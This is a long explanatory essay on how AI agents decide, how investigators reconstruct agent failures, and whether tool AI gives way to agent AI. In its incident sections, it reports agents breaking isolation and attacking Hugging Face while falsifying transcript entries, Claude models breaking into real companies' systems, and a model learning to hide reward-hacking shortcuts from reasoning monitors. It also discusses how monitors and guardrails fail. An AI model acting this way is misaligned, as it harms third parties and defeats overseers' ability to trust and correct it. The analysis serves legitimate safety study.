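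Reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce causal decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees each individual action instead of the general policy, the opaque box is usually full when the agent takes one box and usually empty when it takes both, so ordinary learning leads the agent to take one box. This may be why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents learned a value for each whole policy rather than for each action, and came to choose the policy that evidential decision theory recommends. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to develop agents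 that evaluate policies directly.

The source of the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of what the agent does. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. Suppose the overseer never opens the opaque box and scores the choice by the evidential calculation above. The agent will then take one box to maximise its score, even if its own reasoning is purely causal. The decision theory that best fits a trained agent therefore depends on what it learns values for, what others can predict about it and how its trainers score it, as well as on the learning algorithm.

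### What language models do

Language models have also read what people have written about Newcomb's problem, so their answers may reflect those arguments as well as anything they learned from rewards. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues tested models with questions about similar problems. Some questions had uncontroversial answers and measured ability, while others measured the model's attitude on points that decision theorists dispute. More capable models tended to favour the evidential view.

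The trend has continued in at least one newer model family. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models tended to view evidential theory more favourably. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, in Cooper's view, evidential theory gives the same answer as functional decision theory, a rival that treats the choices of similar agents as logically linked. Those disagreements therefore can't show that the model prefers functional decision theory. Another 16 partly non-evidential answers came from questions that also measured something else, such as agreement with a particular argument. Cooper thinks these answers made the model's evidential score too low.

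These questions measure a model's stated views on decisions, which may differ from its behavior. Kundu and colleagues therefore had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a purchasing version of the game, two factories' agents each decide whether to order the bearings they need or hoard them. Suppose each agent gets 3 points if both order normally and 1 if both hoard. If only one hoards, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Hoarding earns an agent more whatever the other does, so it is the right choice under causal theory. But if the agents are copies that always choose alike, they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, so ordering normally is the right choice under evidential theory.

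The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected, the equivalent of hoarding, nearly every time. When they gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten games, but not at all at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

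The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests that they did so mainly for their own benefit, not out of concern for the other player. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. The best choice then depends heavily on what they assumed about the remaining cases. With the payoffs above, if the other player hoards whenever it doesn't copy, ordering normally is better once similarity exceeds 33%. If it does the opposite whenever it doesn't copy, similarity has to exceed 71%.

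Some of this behaviour is hard to describe as careful evidential reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged the similarity themselves by reading the other player's reasoning, they consistently rated it very high and cooperated more reliably. That works well between two copies of a cooperative model, but an agent that overestimates its similarity to the other player may get nothing because it orders normally while the other hoards.

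## Explaining and judging an agent's decisions after the fact

A utility function fitted to many choices describes how an agent tends to decide, but when one run goes badly, the people responsible want to know why the agent acted as it did that time and whether its decision was a bad one. A purchasing agent might leave a factory short of bearings because it misread an email, because a supplier deceived it, or because it took a sensible risk and was unlucky. An engineer who can't tell which of these happened may change a part of the system that was working correctly.

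### What a trajectory records

The main evidence is the trajectory, which records in order what the agent observed, what it wrote while reasoning, what it did and what happened. Suppose the manager approves bearings at $4.00 each and lets the agent accept small price rises without asking. The agent counts anything up to 2% as small, and the supplier raises the price by 2% before every monthly order.

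| Order | Observation | Written reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price is $4.08 | 2% above the last price, so a small rise | Places the order |
| 2 | The price is $4.16 | 2% above the last price, so a small rise | Places the order |
| 12 | The price is $5.07 | 2% above the last price, so a small rise | Places the order |

After a year the factory is paying 27% more than the manager approved, although no row contains an obvious mistake.

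Real trajectories are much longer and can have gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times, and most were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96, agents had falsified some entries, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An investigator therefore needs some records that the agent could not alter, such as the supplier's own copy of an order.

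### Finding the step that went wrong

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually look for one faulty function call or exhausted resource. Foster argues that an agent's failure may instead result from a series of decisions that were each reasonable in context. With several agents, the order of events is also partly unknown, and an investigator has to work out what each agent knew at the time.

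One common definition of the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. An engineer can look for it by restoring the agent's state just before a suspect step, changing that step and letting the run continue. This works well when the failure comes from a single mistake, such as misreading an email.

The definition doesn't work for the rising price. If the agent had refused any one of the 12 rises and the rest had gone ahead, the factory would still be paying 24% too much, so no single step qualifies. The fault is in the agent's rule, which was to compare each price with the last one instead of the approved one. The definition can also pick an unhelpful step. If the agent orders the wrong size and a later check misses it, correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure. The definition selects the ordering mistake because it came first,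 but repairing the check might prevent more failures.

Language models have been poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in the logs, and the researchers tested whether models could identify them. The best results were 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. But some of the difficulty probably comes from the question, which assumes that a single step decided each failure.

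METR relied on newer models because no team could have read its material in the time available. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly having agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. These agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors. That opinion suggests a stronger model's analysis still needs checking, though it isn't a measurement of accuracy, and METR often found the analysis hard to check.

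### How far written reasoning reveals reasons

The written reasoning in a trajectory can be an unreliable explanation, because a model may leave out something that influenced its choice or give a reason that didn't. Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

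*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that a model's use of terms associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise applies directly to their number. The figures then work out roughly as follows:

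| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was growing. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model did not mention one shortcut in nine.

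The agents in the Hugging Face incident may have been more open. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, yet they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If that is right, those transcripts are better evidence of motive than reasoning from a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts, though they could still be incomplete.

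An engineer can test the supposed reason for an agent's decision by changing that reason and seeing whether the decision changes. If a purchasing agent writes that it chose a supplier for fast delivery, the engineer can replay the decision with a later delivery date for that supplier. If the agent still chooses the same supplier, it probably had another reason.

### Judging a decision by what the agent knew

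Knowing why an agent acted isn't enough to judge whether it acted well. The simplest standard is the result. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, for example, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) measure an agent's reliability by the share of tasks it completes correctly. Good and bad luck tend to even out over hundreds of runs but not in a single incident, so the measure makes more sense for many runs than for one.

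The economist Herbert Simon offered a different standard, which he called bounded rationality. He argued that real decision-makers have limited information, computing power and time, so they look for an option that is good enough. Foster applies this to agents and suggests calling an agent's behaviour correct when its decisions were sensible given its information and abilities.

In the earlier choice between paying $1,500 for express delivery and risking a $10,000 stoppage, the agent is right to choose ordinary delivery if the risk is only 5%. If the lorry then breaks down and production stops, the decision was a mistake judged by its result, but not by Simon's standard.

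The standard can be strict, because an agent also decides how much effort to put into gathering information. Suppose the agent could have paid $2 for a tracking report that would reveal any delay early enough to switch to express delivery. In 5% of cases the report would save $10,000 − $1,500 = $8,500, so it is worth 0.05 × $8,500 = $425 on average. An agent that doesn't buy it has made a bad decision, even if the bearings arrive on time.

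To be usable on a real incident, the standard must also cover the agent's permissions and how the agent handled evidence. An agent can choose sensible means to do something it had no authority to do. And a sincere belief doesn't excuse a decision if the agent ignored good evidence against that belief.

### Why OpenAI's agents joined the attack

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to retrieve secret data by exploiting one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

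METR inferred their motives from the transcripts and from over 70,000 messages and files. For the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI analyst listed every motive it could find in the reasoning:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, the program that would grade them, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
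| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of these agents and finding solutions or past attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help and were looking for anything useful.

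The agents' behaviour supports parts of this account. One agent that coordinated much of the work sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none. That fits a motive tied to the test, although the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. The evidence that agents wanted to help each other is stronger than a reader would expect from the 21 in the table. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the experiment. But a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of this helping may have been habit.

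OpenAI had shut down the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the participating agents, so nobody could run a more direct test by replaying its decisions with a motive removed. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5% or so and also analysed the transcripts. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

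Most of the agents' work turned out to be unnecessary, even for their own goal of passing. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. Their mistake was reasonable given what they knew, because their instructions warned that other approaches would fail and the paper on ExploitGym described the check.

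The agents' belief about the scorer doesn't excuse the attack, because many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent with an impossible task could have reported failure. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person about other agents' misconduct, and none that tried.

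The inquiry explains the agents' decisions better than their disposition to make them. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for investigations into how such motives arise from training and deployment, but that question was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI for this inquiry. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

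### What Anthropic's models believed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. In July, Anthropic had said that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because of this false information. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

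The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment for only 1%.

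That comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model ignored the question in 27% of its reasoning. They also lacked the context of the exercise, and a reasonable agent would give some weight to being told it was in a simulation. As Anthropic pointed out in July, hacking exercises often include realistic details. But these points justify only limited doubt that the systems are real. Suppose the instructions reduce the chance that they are real to 1%, and the model then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely if they are real. The odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%.

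Replays gave stronger evidence. Anthropic added signs that the systems were real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It abandoned the original plan every time only when a line in its data stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. So for most of the run, its decision doesn't seem to have depended on the belief it kept writing down.

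It is harder to tell whether the belief was sincere. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

Simon's standard gives a verdict without settling this. In one replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Going ahead then makes sense only if

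0.95 × benefit of continuing > 0.05 × harm to a real target

which means that the harm must be less than 19 times the benefit. Progress in a practice exercise is worth very little compared with breaking into a company, so the decision was bad even on the model's own estimate. It also never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real.

In the same run, each step seems to have made it easier to continue, so the harmful step may be the wrong place to look for the cause. When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them up to about 88% of the time shortly after committing to the plan, around action 70. By the time it published the package, around action 1,400, it hardly ever did. An engineer who examined only the later step would find a model that seemed convinced it was doing no harm. A reminder of the task's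 limits stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if three turns had passed.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, Anthropic found that evidence of the company's long history made no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model was active there from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator stopped the activity completely. The original instructions hadn't stated which systems were in scope, which partly excuses the model's assumption. But the model almost never questioned that assumption, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

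An internal research model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack, but it may mostly have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone judging by results would have credited it with good judgement and rated it above either of the others.

Anthropic trusts these replays' comparisons between conditions more than their exact rates, for three reasons. The replays start from transcripts that already contain bad behaviour, which a model may simply continue. A Claude model often had to simulate the outside systems' responses, and other models graded many of the answers. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

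Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor that checks which systems an agent's actions reach would not depend on the agent's own account of those actions.

The internal model's replays also suggest a simple fix. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, and the model had looked for another. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the shutdown.

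## Whether intelligence can be built without agency

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled, and they used that skill to do something nobody had asked for. A company that wants the skill without the risk might prefer a system that only answers questions and leaves any action to people. AlphaFold works this way, but it only predicts protein structures. It is less clear whether a system with much broader intelligence could work this way, or whether anyone would choose it over one that acts.

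### Tool AI and agent AI

A tool AI produces answers and people decide what to do with them, while an agent AI acts on its own choices. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, emphasized this distinction in a 2012 critique of AI safety researchers who he thought had neglected it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern quotes Karnofsky's description of how tool AIs and agent AIs differ. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, such as driving time. The tool then displays the result in a form the user can understand, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. It has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another route. In purchasing, a tool would rank three suppliers and leave the buyer to place the order, while an agent would place the order itself.

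Karnofsky thought that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats this as a fairly concrete prediction and reports that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed at the time. He replied that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously what developers would or should make.

A tool and an agent share the same first step, so an engineer can turn a tool into an agent by changing only the second. A tool is therefore easy to offer, but it is hard to prevent people from turning it into an agent.

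### Gwern's case that tools give way to agents

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools twice over, because they are worth more to their users and because acting makes them more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts from the premise that people want a finished result, and a tool leaves some of the work undone. A driver would rather arrive without driving than get directions, and a factory manager would rather have bearings on the shelf than a ranking of suppliers.

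People are also slow. Suppose a model takes 10 minutes to repair a software fault and a person takes 50 minutes to review the repair. Doubling the model's speed cuts the total only from 60 minutes to 55, while removing the review cuts it to 10. As the model gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. The effect varies a lot between jobs. In the purchase of bearings, the manager's approval takes two days out of about 23, so removing it would save only 9% of the time.

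A company might still keep people involved to catch mistakes, but Gwern expects them to get worse at it. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly lost because of their own errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Once people add more errors than they remove, competition pushes them out.

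Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to answer, so the best agent can always match the best tool and can beat it wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from exploring. Gwern also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so it doesn't show whether the agents companies train will be better than tools or whether they will be safe.

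The more substantial argument is that learning goes faster when the learner chooses what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a bearing fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 units, to the nearest unit. A fixed schedule that tests every unit takes 99 tests. The engineer could instead start at 50 and choose 25 or 75 next, depending on the result. Each test then halves the remaining range, so seven are enough, because 2⁷ = 128. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels of AI. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

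This list shows that choosing matters, but it uses the word "action" too broadly. A network that attends to one sentence more than another doesn't change anything in the world. Even the seven tests don't require an agent, since a tool could name the next load and the engineer could apply it. The engineer would lose some time but learn just as much. A system does need to act for itself when there are millions of choices, as in AlphaGo's games against itself, but those games took place on a simulated board. Gwern answers that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, and that a system can do more the more layers it controls. That may be true, but developers can still decide how many layers a system controls.

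Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But Gwern claims that agents eventually outcompete non-agent systems when the tasks are hard and valuable enough.

### Armstrong's argument about the best plan

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even if people resist all this pressure and keep their AI as a tool, its answers may still lead them to turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever, fast and possibly able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to run the tool as an agent with that goal.

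A manager might ask an AI tool for the cheapest way to keep 5,000 parts in stock all year. A correct answer could well be to connect the tool to the warehouse records and the ordering system and let it run. A plan could also do this less openly, by copying the tool's software into another program or having the staff consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out its decisions. Gwern cites Armstrong's related point that the summary a person reads may omit a plan's main drawback or make the plan sound better than it is.

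One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would simply stop. Armstrong replied that the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Another reader thought the scenario was too vague to teach much. Armstrong partly agreed, saying that the argument certainly works in a toy example and that the real question is how far it generalises.

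The word "want" in the title is misleading because the argument doesn't require the tool to have a motive. It requires only that someone ask for the best plan and that the tool answer accurately. People can refuse the plan, but Gwern's economic argument gives reasons to expect that many would accept it.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

A system that estimates probabilities and never searches for the best plan might avoid the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It argues that agency is dangerous only when all three are present. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and have no goals.

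It has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose a supplier has missed two deliveries, and an AI system is estimating the chance that the next one will be late. The system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the supplier's plant is overloaded, which would make the chance 60%, and 30% to the theory that the supplier had bad luck, which would make it 10%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. If the system is well calibrated, about 45% of the deliveries it rates this way will be late. Keeping both theories in the calculation prevents the system from becoming confident too early.

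Bengio and colleagues define a system as having goals if it prefers some outcomes in the world to others. A forecaster has no such preference if its training scores it in the same way whether deliveries are late or on time. Two features of the design are meant to keep the forecaster free of such preferences, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets them out formally.

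One method proposed for Scientist AI is contextualisation, which separates claims from facts in the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue a supplier's email as a supplier would, and may pick up people's motives along with their style. Scientist AI would record that the supplier wrote "the goods will arrive on Friday", and treat their arrival on Friday as a separate statement with its own probability. It would then explain the supplier's wish to reassure a customer rather than imitate it.

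The other is consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about. If a system forecasts a shortage of bearings, factories may hoard them and cause the shortage. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would favour such self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed set of records. Engineers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but they may not use those events to choose between versions of the current system.

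A scaffold does any acting. It is ordinary code that surrounds the predictor and that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as the part that receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The complete system can therefore be an agent. Bengio aims to keep agency out of the predictor, which nobody can read.

### A check on other agents

Bengio and colleagues expect some companies to build powerful agents whatever the risks, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability of harm with and without a certain output, and block the output if the difference is too large. The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds:

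ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the output goes ahead, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a threshold that people set. If a purchase would raise the chance of a serious loss from 1% to 3%, the difference is about 1.1, so a guardrail with α = 1 would block it. The paper defines this rule for the predictor's own answers. For an agent's actions, p₀ would have to be the probability of harm under some safe default, because doing nothing can also cause harm.

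A guardrail is useless if it is itself dangerous, and the central theorem of the 2026 paper concerns that risk. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R uses a huge hypothetical set of randomly initialised predictors, grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

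The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number is probably still misleading, because a predictor that had failed to learn one general fact, such as that flattery can feed a delusion, might make most of those mistakes together.

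### Objections and Bengio's replies

Armstrong's worry applies to Scientist AI in a modified form. The system wouldn't produce a plan unprompted, but a user could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, carry out the best one, report what happened and ask again. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this would turn the system into an agent. It proposes having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, and relying on security measures and law for the rest. This is a sensible precaution, but it is needed because the predictor's lack of goals doesn't protect anyone from the goals of its users.

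A second objection, similar to Gwern's, is that good science requires choosing experiments. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can support this choice without having goals of its own. If two theories about late deliveries predict the same result for an experiment, running it won't help decide between them, but if they predict opposite results, it will. Ranking experiments this way requires only probabilities. Someone still has to run the experiments, and some AI systems already run their own. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that takes research from the first idea to a finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes another, called Albert, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another chooses which to test next. These systems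 have a head start, but neither is evidence that a predictor working with a human laboratory team would do worse.

It is also unclear whether the system would learn to judge facts. Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all text consists of claims, so the system would seldom see a statement marked as true. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever the data contain a claim, the system has to consider that the claim may have been made because it is true, which gives it practice in judging facts. They call this an assumption that needs testing. They also accept that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and its explanations would omit these.

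*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a paper on filters for AI systems, challenges the use of non-agentic AI as a guardrail. According to the paper, a filter weaker than the model it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio and colleagues already require a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it monitors, which raises the paper's question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One possible answer is that the guardrail only has to judge a proposed action, while the agent has to find it and carry it out. Another is that a company might depend on an agent and want to make it safer. Neither answer helps if the guardrail costs as much to run as the agent, which is likely according to the paper.

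Bengio largely agrees with Gwern about competition. The 2025 paper describes companies and countries racing to build agents, and argues that the pressure selects for more autonomous ones. It proposes international coordination, which might be easier to achieve if a safer system offered many of the same benefits. This proposal relies on political cooperation and gives no reason to think that tools would win in a market. Competition could also undermine the design itself, because a company that drops versions its customers dislike is choosing predictors by their consequences, which consequence-invariance forbids.

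### What exists in late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main result so far is the safety argument of July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument is formal, rests on assumptions, and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The paper itself specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It proposes ways to test the assumptions but reports no experiments on a working predictor.

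In experiments LawZero published on existing language models, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity for one sentence, and models from three families could often identify which one. This suggests that a model might one day be able to detect that it is in training. The results give reason to worry about current models more than they test whether AI without agency would work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail.

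The Claude Mythos 5 incident would make a good early test, since Anthropic's new monitors would have treated the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. A system with working contextualisation should record only that the model wrote this, and separately estimate how likely it was to be true. Researchers could give such a system the transcript up to just before the malicious package went out and check its estimated probability of harm.

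### What the spread of agents bears out

Events since 2025 support Gwern's economic premises well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that companies are making their systems agentic because it is profitable and users want it. Anthropic's figures also show that its more experienced users gave its coding agent more freedom. Karnofsky was right that developers could build a capable general system as a tool, since early chatbots were close to that. But tools did not remain the default for long after engineers put the same models in a loop.

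The premise that people become poor checkers also has support, since most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. However, people still appeared to be involved in most of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled.

The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher when it could write and run its own programs, which is what Gwern would predict for a system that chooses its own computations. The programs ran in a sealed container, so the result doesn't show that a system has to act on the outside world to become more intelligent. Language models also got much of their breadth from predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to Bengio's method than to Gwern's.

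Armstrong's argument remains almost untested, because people didn't need a model's advice to think of turning models into agents. They saw that connecting models to tools would be useful.

The incidents of 2026 bear on a different premise, that training for results can produce goals nobody specified. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written that September, asks how such behaviour arises because of these incidents. The incidents strengthen the case for seeking an alternative, but they can't show that Scientist AI would be one.

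The popularity of agents does not show that a predictor without goals would be less intelligent, because no company has put comparable resources into building one. To find out, researchers would have to train a predictor and an agent with the same data and computing budget, let the agent choose its own experiments, and compare how well each explains results that neither has seen.
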